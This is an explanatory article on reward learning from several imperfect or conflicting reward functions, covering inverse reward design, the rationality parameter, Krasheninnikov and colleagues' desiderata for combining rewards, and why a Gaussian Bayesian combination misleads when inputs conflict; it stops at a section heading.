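# Informativeness versus robustness when learning from several imperfect reward functions

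## What does it mean to learn from several imperfect reward functions?

A reward function assigns a number to each situation that an artificial agent can bring about, and the agent chooses its actions to collect the highest total it can. Writing a reward function that captures what people want from a real task is hard. Researchers in reward learning therefore try to infer one from evidence, such as what people say, what they do, or a reward function that somebody wrote and got partly wrong. A learner with more than one piece of evidence can end up with reward functions that contradict each other.

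Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says that she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always eats the cake. A program that learns from language may infer with confidence that Alice prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may infer just as confidently that she prefers cake. Each conclusion depends on an assumption about how the evidence relates to her preferences. Alice may have praised the toast to impress her friends, which the first program did not account for. Or she may be trying to eat better and giving in to cake in moments of weakness, which the second program treated as her considered preference. At least one of these confident conclusions is wrong, and the learner that receives both is not told which.

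How often someone chooses an option does not by itself show what they value most. In the experiments of *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people saw an agent choose a donut store more often than the alternative. When judging whether the agent valued donuts most, they considered how it seemed to plan as well as how often it chose the store. This is evidence about how people infer each other's preferences, but it does not show whether they would infer Alice's correctly.

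The *true reward* is the reward function that captures what the people concerned want, and the learner never sees it. An *input reward* is a reward function that the learner receives and treats as evidence about the true reward. *Misspecification* is an error in an input reward, or in the assumed link between that input and the true reward. Krasheninnikov and his co-authors decline to say what the true reward is in Alice's case, and ask what a learner should believe while it is unknown.

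### Rewards, policies and behaviour

The standard setting for these questions is the Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and, in this work, a fixed number of steps. In a toy kitchen, the state is the agent's position and the amounts of flour, dough, cake, toast and pasta, and the actions are moving, cooking and doing nothing. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "turn flour into dough, then dough into cake".

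Most of the work on combining rewards assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of the state, and the reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$$

Here $f(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\theta$ lists the weights. With a weight of 3 on cakes and 1 on pasta, a kitchen that contains one of each has a reward of 4.

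The *feature expectations* of a policy, written $\mathcal{F}$, are the expected totals of each feature when an agent follows that policy. For example, the feature expectations of a policy that always books a certain flight are that flight's price and duration. If the reward is linear in the features with weights $\theta$, the policy's expected return is $\theta^\top \mathcal{F}$, so it depends on the policy only through its feature expectations.

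Krasheninnikov and colleagues give a second example of conflicting evidence about Alice, in which her assistant can book one of four flights: 1 dollar and 9 hours, 2 dollars and 5 hours, 6 dollars and 2 hours, or 9 dollars and 1 hour. Alice's request for the shortest flight yields an input reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights and yield −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Under the first reward, the one-hour flight scores −18 and the nine-hour flight −82. Under the second, these scores are swapped. Either of the two middle flights could also be best. For example, a true reward of −1 per dollar and −2 per hour would favour the two-hour flight.

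Different weights can also produce identical behaviour. Doubling every weight does not change any decision, and the weight on a feature that never occurs in a given environment has no effect there.

### Where input rewards come from

The most direct source is a person who writes the reward function. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, explain that the measure experts care about is often sparse (1 for success and 0 otherwise), so an agent learns slowly from it. Experts therefore substitute a reward function that gives more frequent feedback, which they find by ad hoc trial and error. Designers can also write several reward functions on purpose. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), they wrote a separate one for each training environment, and the robot combined them. Users found this easier than writing one function for all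 the environments, and it gave better solutions. However, the experimenters had shown them the desired path in advance, which a real designer would have to think up.

A learner can also infer a reward function from demonstrations or comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task and the learner looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did. For example, someone who walks around a rug to reach a goal presumably values both the goal and a clean rug. In comparisons, the person sees two paths and picks the better one. If the rewards are linear and the learner assumes the answer is correct, a single comparison removes half of the possible weightings.

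Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the state of the world also carries information. Suppose a person tells a household robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been moving about the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it. Their algorithm infers from this a negative weight on broken vases. The researchers then added the inferred reward to the one the person had specified, which was an early case of combining two input rewards.

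These kinds of evidence look unlike each other, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one model covers them all. In each case a person chooses from a set of options, some of them implicit. Someone who gives a demonstration could have performed any other path, and someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on. The model assumes that the person chooses option $c$ with probability

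$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the true reward of the robot behaviour to which the option corresponds and the sum runs over all the options. Better options are exponentially more likely. The number $\beta$, the *rationality parameter*, expresses how reliably the person's choice is assumed to follow the true reward. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost never picks anything but the best option. The set of options is itself an assumption, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that a learner which gets an implicit set wrong may infer a worse reward.

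Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, still apply versions of the model to demonstrations and comparisons, and add separate models for ratings and emergency stops. They argue for using several types of feedback at once because each leaves part of the reward undetermined. For instance, a demonstration constrains the reward only along the expert's path, and a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses up to six types, with a reward model for each, and combines the models in an ensemble.

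### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argued that a learner should treat a hand-written reward function as one more observation, even though, unlike the other sources, it already has the form of an answer. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. Her reward function works on test maps with dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought of and which her reward function does not penalise. If the robot takes the function literally, it may drive into the lava.

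Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that the engineer wrote a reward function that led to good behaviour in the training environment she had in mind. Her function is therefore good evidence about what she wants on dirt and grass, but no evidence about what she wants on lava. The inference has the following steps.

1. Take the designed reward $\tilde\theta$ and work out how an agent that optimises it would behave in the training environment. This gives the feature expectations $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$.
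2. For a candidate true reward $\theta^*$, compute how good that behaviour would really be. This is the true return, $\theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$.
3. Assume that the designer's probability of writing $\tilde\theta$ rises exponentially with this true return:

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \theta^{*\top}\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}\right)$$

4. Reverse the direction with Bayes' rule, multiplying by the prior probability of each candidate:

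$$P(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta) \propto P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*)\, P(\theta^*)$$

The proportionality sign in step 3 leaves out most of the computation. To turn the expression into a probability, the learner has to divide by a sum over every reward function the designer might have written instead, and each of those requires solving a separate planning problem. The sum matters because it lowers the probability of any candidate true reward that the designer could easily have served much better with a different function. If that candidate were correct, she probably would have written that function.

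The model leaves the true weight on lava undecided. No behaviour in the training environment touches lava, so the lava entry in $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$ is zero for every reward function the engineer could have written. The true weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and drops out. A candidate that punishes lava heavily explains the engineer's choice as well as one that ignores lava, so the learner's uncertainty about that weight remains the same as in the prior, whatever the value of $\beta$.

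For features that do occur in training, $\beta$ determines how much the learner infers from the designer's choice of reward function. Suppose she could have written either of two reward functions, and that under some candidate for the true reward, the first leads to a return of 3 and the second to a return of 1. Under the model, she is about 7 times as likely to write the first if $\beta = 1$, and about 400 times as likely if $\beta = 3$. If she wrote the second, the learner should consider the candidate somewhat less likely when $\beta = 1$ and almost rule it out when $\beta = 3$.

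Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors offer a more concrete reading of this number. To save computing, one of their methods replaces the sum over possible reward functions with a sum over possible paths through the environment, borrowed from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a demonstrator takes better paths with exponentially higher probability. The evidence for a candidate $\theta$ then becomes

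$$\left(\frac{\exp(\theta^\top \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta})}{\int \exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))\, d\tau}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\tau$ ranges over paths and $f(\tau)$ is the feature total of a path. The fraction in brackets is what the borrowed method would assign to one demonstration with the feature totals $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$. Independent demonstrations multiply, so raising the fraction to the power $\beta$ is the same as observing $\beta$ identical demonstrations. The robot works out what the designed reward would make it do, pretends that an expert showed it this behaviour $\beta$ times, and learns from the imaginary data. The more skill in reward design it attributes to the person, the more demonstrations it pretends to have.

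The rationality parameter therefore sets how informative we assume the person's choice to be. If one candidate makes a single demonstration twice as probable as another does, then $\beta = 1$ gives odds of 2 to 1 between them and $\beta = 10$ gives odds of 1,024 to 1. The designer wrote one reward function in both cases, so $\beta = 10$ assumes that it is as informative as ten demonstrations. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the evidence becomes a constraint that rules out any reward function under which the person's choice was worse than some alternative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this limit to turn demonstrations into firm preferences.

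The interpretation in terms of demonstrations applies only to the approximation. The parameter that sets how often the designer makes mistakes doesn't change what kind of mistakes they are. A person who consistently forgets the value of her own time makes a different, systematic kind of error, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors left to future work.

### Why keep a distribution over rewards

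IRD returns a *reward distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible true reward. The reward functions with nonzero probability form its *support*. A single best guess would be simpler to work with, but it can't distinguish a feature known not to matter from one about which nothing is known. In the engineer's reward function, lava has a weight of zero because she never considered it. Shah and colleagues found the same fault in their own method when they moved the vase far from any path that the person would sensibly have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that the person cared about it, so the algorithm inferred a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on the way to its goal. A distribution can have a narrow peak at zero for a feature that people are known to be indifferent to and a wide spread for one on which there is no evidence.

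The distribution should depend on how the agent will use it. Krasheninnikov et al. consider an agent that tries to maximise reward while it can still learn more about the true reward, and they identify three things it must balance.

The agent has to earn reward while it is still learning. The owners of a household robot would not want it to put off baking a cake until it had learned how they want their walls painted.

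The assistant should also seek more information when it is worth the effort. With the four flights, it should ask Alice how she weighs money against time before booking. It has a reason to ask only if its distribution includes reward functions that favour different flights.

The agent also needs to keep its options open, because cooking, like many other activities, is irreversible. In the toy kitchen, dough can become cake or toast, but pasta must be made directly from flour. An agent that is unsure between cake and toast can safely make dough and then stop. If pasta is also a possibility, making dough gives up that option. *Option value* is the ability to pursue other possible rewards later, and an agent can protect it only for rewards to which its distribution assigns non-negligible probability.

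Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an agent that simply maximises expected reward behaves as if the average of the distribution over reward functions were the true reward. The spread of the distribution therefore does not affect its behaviour. For this reason, they gave their own agent a cautious planning rule.

### Assumed and actual informativeness

An agent can earn reward now most easily with a narrow distribution over reward functions, which makes clear what it should do. To ask useful questions and keep its options open, it needs a distribution wide enough to include the true reward even when the inputs are wrong. Suppose that two input rewards both lead a robot to wash dishes with soap. A learner that relies on this agreement gives probability only to rewards that favour soap, so its robot washes the dishes without asking questions. If soap would ruin one of the pans and neither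 input accounts for this, the robot will ruin the pan without asking first, because no reward function in its distribution gives it a reason to ask. A wider distribution would save the pan, but it would also lead to questions and delays over dishes that are safe to wash with soap.

That is the tradeoff between informativeness and robustness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that robustness to misspecification falls "the more informative we assume the input rewards are". The word "assume" matters because how much an input reveals depends on the person and the circumstances, while how much the learner takes it to reveal is a modelling choice. Raising $\beta$ changes the learner's assumption, not how careful the designer was.

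*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example that distinguishes the two. A robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. If she is just going to her destination, and would use grass and pavement equally often if both were allowed, her choice is weak evidence that grass is forbidden. Starting from even odds, the probability rises to two thirds. If she is deliberately teaching the robot, she would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so the robot can conclude from her choice that grass is forbidden. A robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching becomes certain when the evidence supports only two-to-one odds. But when she is teaching, a robot that assumes so is better off, because it can safely be certain where a robot that doesn't recognise a teacher would stay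 in doubt.

Actual informativeness varies between sources too. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that researchers have usually set the rationality parameter to the same constant for every kind of feedback, and found that this hides real differences. When people act very suboptimally, comparisons reveal more than demonstrations, even if the rationality level is the same for both.

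How much a learner should conclude from Alice's praise of toast therefore depends on whom she was talking to, and how much it should conclude from the cake depends on how often she regrets it. A learner with an accurate account of both could use all of the evidence without losing robustness, but it usually has no such account. The conflict between toast and cake at least shows that one of its assumptions is wrong. When two input rewards share a mistake, as with the soap, there is no conflict to expose it.

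## What exactly is traded against what?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues express the tradeoff as four desiderata for the distribution that a learner forms from two input rewards. Two concern possible errors in the inputs, one concerns behaviour on which the inputs agree, and one concerns the balance between them. For some pairs of inputs, no distribution can meet all four.

Below, $\tilde\theta^1$ and $\tilde\theta^2$ are the weights of the two input rewards, $\theta_i$ is the weight on feature $i$, and $\mathcal{F}^{\theta}$ stands for the feature expectations of an agent that optimises $\theta$.

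### Covering the errors the inputs may contain

Suppose that each weight in an input reward has a small chance of being wrong, and that an error in one input makes an error in the other no more likely. If the inputs then have different weights on some feature, one of the two is probably right. Which input is right can vary from feature to feature, so the true reward may share its cake weight with the first input and its toast weight with the second. A *recombined reward* copies each weight from one input or the other:

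$$\Theta^{\text{recomb}} = \{\theta : \theta_i \in \{\tilde\theta^1_i, \tilde\theta^2_i\} \text{ for every feature } i\}$$

The first desideratum is that the support should include every recombined reward. If the inputs differ on $k$ features, there are $2^k$ such rewards, including the inputs themselves.

As a hypothetical example of what this coverage gains, suppose there are two inputs with ten feature weights each, and each weight has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. There is about a 58% chance that at least one input has all ten weights right. There is about a 90% chance that each true weight appears in at least one input, which makes the true reward one of the recombined rewards.

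The second desideratum deals with inputs that get the relative importance of two features wrong. The ratio of two weights, $\theta_i/\theta_j$, determines how much of one feature is worth giving up for the other. If the inputs have different ratios, the true ratio may lie anywhere between them, so the support should include rewards with every intermediate ratio.

Alice's four flights are the paper's example. Set the dollar weight to −1 and the hour weight to $-w$, so that $w$ is the number of dollars that an hour of her time is worth. The flight that costs 1 dollar and takes 9 hours then has a total cost of $1 + 9w$, and the flight that costs 2 dollars and takes 5 hours has a total cost of $2 + 5w$. The two are equal at $w = 1/4$. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not work out these thresholds, but the same arithmetic gives all of them:

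| Value of an hour, $w$ | Best flight |
|---|---|
| below 1/4 | $1, 9 hours |
| 1/4 to 4/3 | $2, 5 hours |
| 4/3 to 3 | $6, 2 hours |
| above 3 | $9, 1 hour |

Alice's request for the shortest flight gives weights of (−1, −9), so $w$ is 9. Her past bookings give weights of (−9, −1), so $w$ is 1/9. A distribution that contains only these two rewards never favours either of the middle flights. Recombining the weights adds the rewards (−1, −1) and (−9, −9). Under both, an hour is worth one dollar, which leads to the 2-dollar flight. No recombined reward leads to the 6-dollar flight, so a learner that covers all of them can still miss what Alice wants.

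If the distribution covers every value of $w$ between 1/9 and 9, the assistant has a reason to ask Alice questions, and it can use the table to choose them. It can first ask whether she would pay 4/3 of a dollar to save an hour, which separates the two cheaper flights from the two faster ones. A second question, about a quarter of a dollar or 3 dollars depending on her answer, then determines which flight to book.

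### Acting on what the inputs agree on

A distribution that covered every conceivable error would give the agent little guidance. Almost any irreversible action is bad under some reward function, so an agent that protects its option value might do nothing. The third desideratum prevents this by requiring that, if both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the distribution do so too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues formalise this requirement in three versions of different strength.

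The strong version applies to one feature at a time:

$$\mathcal{F}_i^{\tilde\theta^1} = \mathcal{F}_i^{\tilde\theta^2} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{F}_i^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}_i^{\tilde\theta^1} \text{ for every } \theta \text{ in the support}$$

For example, if neither input leads the agent to make pasta, no reward function in the support may do so, even if the inputs disagree about everything else.

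The medium version applies only when the inputs agree on every feature:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} \text{ for every } \theta \text{ in the support}$$

The weak version applies only when all the recombined rewards agree as well:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\theta'} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2} \text{ for every } \theta' \in \Theta^{\text{recomb}} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} \text{ for every } \theta \text{ in the support}$$

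The strong version is the most useful of the three, because two sources will often agree on part of a task. According to the paper, exact agreement on every feature is likely to be uncommon in real situations. All three formulas are also stricter than the verbal statement, since they require all of the reward functions and it requires only "most" of them.

The fourth desideratum is balance. The behaviours of the two inputs should be about equally probable when the learner draws a reward function from the distribution:

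$$P(\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1}) \approx P(\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2})$$

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' planner protects the ability to pursue a behaviour roughly in proportion to that behaviour's probability. If 99% of the distribution leads to toast, the planner does little to save dough that could become cake. The condition concerns how often each behaviour occurs, not how large the weights are. An input with a weight of 0.01 on cake and zero on everything else leads to cake just as a weight of 3 would, so the two should count equally.

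Covering the recombined rewards can upset this balance slightly. Suppose one input has a weight of 0.5 on cake, the other a weight of 1 on toast, and all other weights are zero. One of the four recombined rewards leads to cake, two lead to toast and one has no preference, so giving each the same probability favours toast. The learner can correct this by giving the cake reward a higher probability, since the first desideratum requires only that each recombined reward is in the support.

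### When no distribution can meet all the conditions

No such adjustment can reconcile coverage of the recombined rewards with the strong version of informativeness. In the toy kitchen, suppose one input has weights of 3 on cake, 0 on toast and 1 on pasta, and the other has weights of 0, 3 and 1. If there is flour for only one dish, the first leads to cake and the second to toast. Neither leads to pasta, so the strong version excludes every reward function that does. But (0, 0, 1) is a recombined reward, with its cake weight from the second input and its toast weight from the first, and it leads to pasta. Including it in the support, as coverage requires, therefore violates strong informativeness.

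Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this pair of inputs for two tests with opposite correct answers. If the weights may be wrong independently, the agent should keep the flour, because people may want pasta. If the agent can rely on what the inputs agree on, it should make dough, which keeps both cake and toast available. The inputs are identical in the two tests, so the agent cannot tell from them which answer is correct.

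Knowing how errors arise would settle the question. If (0, 0, 1) is the true reward, the first input is wrong about cake and the second about toast. If the first input is the true reward, the second is wrong about both. Either way there are two errors, because every recombined reward requires exactly one error for each feature on which the inputs differ. So if errors are independent and equally likely, and no candidate was more plausible than another to begin with, the four recombined rewards are equally probable, and pasta should get a probability of 25%. The argument fails if errors affect a whole source at once. If Alice was trying to impress her friends, everything inferred from what she said is unreliable, while everything inferred from her past choices may be right. The pasta reward would then require both sources to have failed, each on a different feature.

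The same conflict can arise when the inputs agree completely, as in this example, which is not from the paper. Alice is choosing between flat A, which is near her office and a park, and flat B, which is cheap. With the features in the order office, park and low rent, A is (1, 1, 0) and B is (0, 0, 1). The input rewards are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Under each of them A scores 2 and B scores 1, so both lead to A. The medium version of informativeness therefore excludes any reward that leads to B, including the recombined reward (0, 0, 1).

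Flat A is best under both input reward functions, but for different reasons, and the recombined reward leaves out both reasons. A weighted average of the inputs would still rank flat A highest, because an option that is best under both reward functions is also best under any weighted average of them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the conflict without stating when it occurs in general, but their definitions imply that it occurs exactly when some recombined reward changes behaviour on which the input rewards agree. Coverage requires the support to include every recombined reward, and informativeness requires every reward in the support to preserve the agreed behaviour, so both can hold only if every recombined reward preserves it. If they all do, a distribution that gives each recombined reward the same probability meets both conditions.

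The weak version is compatible with coverage because it requires the learner to trust agreement between the inputs only when no recombined reward changes the behaviour, and in those cases coverage would lead to the same behaviour anyway. In the example of the flats it requires nothing, even though both inputs favour A. Inputs that differ on ten features have 1,024 recombined rewards, and the weak version does not apply if even one of them leads to different behaviour.

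Strong informativeness can also conflict with coverage of intermediate tradeoffs. Suppose Alice's cheapest and fastest flights leave from one airport, the two middle flights leave from another, and neither input gives the airport any weight. Both inputs lead to a flight from the first airport. Strong informativeness treats this coincidence as evidence about what Alice wants, so it excludes every reward that favours a middle flight.

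The paper ends by calling for a softer version of informativeness. One could, for instance, require only that 95% of the distribution preserves the agreed behaviour. The pasta reward could then be in the support, which would remove the contradiction. There would still be a tradeoff between the two aims, because the learner could give the pasta reward a probability of at most 5%, whereas it should give it 25% if the errors are independent.

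### The tradeoff as a matter of degree

In the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, this competition is a matter of degree, because the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly each source counts. If the sources are independent given the true reward, the learner multiplies their likelihoods.

Take the simplest case, with invented rewards. Alice wants either toast or cake, and the two are equally likely at first. The dish that she wants has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. Each source consists of one choice between the dishes. If she wants cake, the model gives a choice of cake the probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$. If she wants toast, it gives the same choice the probability $1/(e^{\beta}+1)$. The ratio of the two is $e^{\beta}$, so each source shifts the logarithm of the odds by $\beta$ towards the dish it favours. Suppose that she really wants toast and that $n$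 sources all favour cake. The probability that remains for the truth is then

$$P(\text{toast}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{n\beta}}$$

| $\beta$ | Truth after one wrong source | Truth after two wrong sources | Truth after two correct sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 88% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At $\beta = 1$ the learner has a good reason to ask Alice before it bakes anything, whether the sources are right or wrong. At $\beta = 5$ it has almost no reason to ask, so it will serve a dish at once, with the same confidence whether the sources have led it to the right dish or the wrong one.

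Both effects hold beyond this example. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves that, from a uniform prior, a learner's belief concentrates on fewer reward functions as the assumed $\beta$ rises. It also proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice $c$, the likelihood of the true reward $r^*$ falls exponentially:

$$P(c \mid r^*, \beta) \le e^{-\beta\Delta}$$

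Here $\Delta$ is the true reward the person gave up by choosing $c$ instead of the best option, so the bound also depends on the size of the mistake. At $\beta = 5$, the bound is about 0.61 when $\Delta = 0.1$ and 0.007 when $\Delta = 1$.

The parameter can also differ between sources, and it then decides which one prevails when they disagree. If the source that favours toast has $\beta = 5$ and the source that favours cake has $\beta = 1$, the learner ends with odds of about 55 to 1 for toast. For the same reason, Baur and colleagues do not have to balance their types of feedback by hand. The influence of each source depends on how well its likelihood describes the person.

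As $\beta$ approaches infinity, each source becomes a constraint. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, represent each piece of feedback by the set of rewards compatible with it and keep only the rewards common to all the sets. They then choose the option with the smallest loss under the worst remaining reward. The guarantee depends on their assumption that the true reward is among those that remain. Suppose two sources both imply that an hour of Alice's time is worth 3 to 9 dollars. The one-hour flight is best throughout that range, so its worst-case loss is zero. But if an hour is actually worth a ninth of a dollar to her, booking that flight leaves her about 7 dollars worse off than booking the cheapest one.

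The harm comes from the gap between the assumed and the actual $\beta$, not from a high $\beta$ in itself. If people choose as the model describes with $\beta = 5$, each source is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and two sources that agree are both wrong in about 0.005% of cases, which is exactly the probability that the learner assigns to the other dish. If people's choices follow $\beta = 1$, two sources that agree are both wrong in about 12% of cases, and a learner that assumes $\beta = 5$ underestimates the risk by a factor of about 2,600.

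When there is no such gap, more information is better. A theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that when two sources leave different things undetermined and neither is strictly more informative, together they leave less undetermined than either does alone.

Better models of people narrow the gap but probably never close it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how behaviour depends on preferences is free of error. It is less clear how much a small error matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but in its experiments the reward error consistently fell as the model came closer to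 real behaviour.

### Why agreement in error is the dangerous case

When two sources with the same $\beta$ disagree about toast and cake, their shifts cancel and the learner returns to even odds. This happens at any value of $\beta$, so the disagreement protects the learner even when $\beta$ is raised. Hard constraints offer a similar safeguard, because there may be no reward that satisfies two contradictory sources.

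Agreement provides no such safeguard, because two wrong sources that agree look exactly like two correct ones. They make the learner more confident than either would alone. The error also takes longer to undo when $\beta$ is higher. After two wrong sources at $\beta = 5$, the learner needs ten correct choices at $\beta = 1$ to return to even odds. If the sources were hard constraints, no later evidence could restore the true reward, because its probability would be zero and Bayes' rule only multiplies that by the new likelihood.

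The calculation also assumes that the sources err independently, and agreement is most misleading when they do not. Suppose Alice tells her friends that she likes cake, and her assistant learns from both her own words and a friend's report. The report only repeats what Alice said, so the log-odds should shift by $\beta$ once, but the learner shifts them twice. If the shared claim is wrong and $\beta = 5$, the learner gives the truth a probability of 0.005% instead of 0.67%.

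Coverage of recombined rewards does not solve this problem, because every recombined reward keeps any weight on which the two inputs agree. If both have the same wrong weight on soap, no recombined reward corrects it, and soap could still ruin the pan. Strong informativeness relies on the inputs being right when they agree on behaviour, while coverage relies on them being right when they agree on a weight. If each input is wrong about a feature 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong about it only 1% of the time. If their errors always have the same cause, both are wrong 10% of the time.

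### Why a new environment raises the price

If a learner will act only in the environment its inputs came from, the support only has to contain a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore allow a weaker form of coverage when the environment stays the same. The rewards in the support must produce every behaviour that the recombined rewards produce, but the support need not contain every recombined reward. In this setting, intermediate tradeoffs matter only insofar as they change what the agent does.

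For the four flights, a distribution over just four values of an hour (1/9, 1/2, 5/2 and 9 dollars) would be enough. Each leads to a different flight, so whatever Alice's time is worth, some reward in the support leads to the flight that is best for her. Now add a fifth flight that costs 4 dollars and takes 3 hours. It is the best choice if an hour is worth between 1 and 2 dollars, but none of the four values leads to it. If an hour is worth 1.20 dollars to Alice, the assistant has no reason to book this flight or to ask about it.

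A new option can also make the inputs disagree. Suppose a third flat becomes available that is cheap and near Alice's office but far from any park. It scores 3 under (2, 0, 1), which beats flat A, but only 1 under (0, 2, 1), which loses to A. The inputs had agreed on A only because each earlier flat was near both the office and a park or near neither. A learner that had kept only one input because both led to the same choice would now miss the conflict.

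Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in a single environment leave some directions of the reward undetermined, however many the learner collects. The inferred reward transfers only to environments where behaviour depends on similar aspects of the reward. Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity.

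That result requires experts who behave as the learner assumes. In an example from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), there are two states, and the expert wants to be in one of them. In one training environment the expert's actions have no effect on the next state, and in the other only one action in one state has an effect. The learner finds a reward under which the expert's behaviour is approximately optimal in both. An agent using this reward performs very poorly in a new environment where a single choice decides whether it stays in the good state. The two training environments meet the formal condition for transfer, but the learned reward contains an error that hardly affects behaviour in them and greatly affects it in the new environment.

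The problem in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' lava example gets worse with a second engineer. Suppose both engineers test their reward functions on maps without lava, and both functions give lava a weight of zero. The shared error has no effect on those maps. But if both functions later lead the robot across the same stretch of lava, strong informativeness requires every reward in the support to do so too. Coverage doesn't protect against this, because every recombined reward also gives lava a weight of zero. Inverse reward design would still leave the weight uncertain.

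## What happens if the reward functions are combined directly?

A learner can combine two input rewards using only their weights, without considering the environment or what an agent would do there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues analyse five such *reward-space methods*. The first uses Bayes' rule and fails when the inputs conflict.

### Bayes' rule when the inputs conflict

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate by the likelihoods of the two inputs:

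$$P(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) \propto P(\theta^*)\, P(\tilde\theta^1 \mid \theta^*)\, P(\tilde\theta^2 \mid \theta^*)$$

This assumes that the inputs are independent given the true reward. The learner also needs a formula for each likelihood. The *Gaussian method* treats each input weight as the true weight plus random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If the prior is flat and both inputs have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the result for each weight is another Gaussian:

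$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tilde\theta^1_i + \tilde\theta^2_i}{2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The second formula does not contain the inputs, so the distribution has the same width whether they agree or not.

Suppose one input gives cake a weight of 0, the other gives it a weight of 10, and $\sigma = 1$. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, the same as if both inputs had been 5. Each input is about 7 standard deviations from the mean. If the first input was right, the learner has practically ruled out the true weight, because it assigns a probability of less than one in 100 million to the weight being below 1.

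The product of the likelihoods shows where the conflict went:

$$e^{-\theta^2/2} \cdot e^{-(\theta-10)^2/2} = e^{-25} \cdot e^{-(\theta-5)^2}$$

The factor $e^{-25}$ is tiny because no weight explains both inputs well, but it is the same for every $\theta$, so it cancels when the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the result is likely to be "garbage".

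When two equally trusted sources disagreed about toast and cake, the learner returned to even odds because there were only two candidates. A weight, however, can take any value between the two that the sources propose. Under Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood falls with the square of the error, so an error of 5 in both inputs is far more probable than an error of 10 in one and none in the other. The learner therefore becomes confident in a compromise that neither source proposed.

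A larger $\sigma$ would make the distribution wider. At $\sigma = 5$ the standard deviation is about 3.5, and both inputs are only 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. But the method fixes $\sigma$ in advance, so the distribution is just as wide when the inputs agree. If both had a weight of 3 on cake, the learner would still give a 20% probability to a negative weight, meaning that people dislike cake.

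The Gaussian method gives some probability to every region of possible weights, so its support includes all the recombined rewards and intermediate tradeoffs, as two of the desiderata require. But a reward function can be in the support and still have no practical influence on what the agent does, as is the case for both inputs in the example with 0 and 10.

### More inputs do not correct a wrong model

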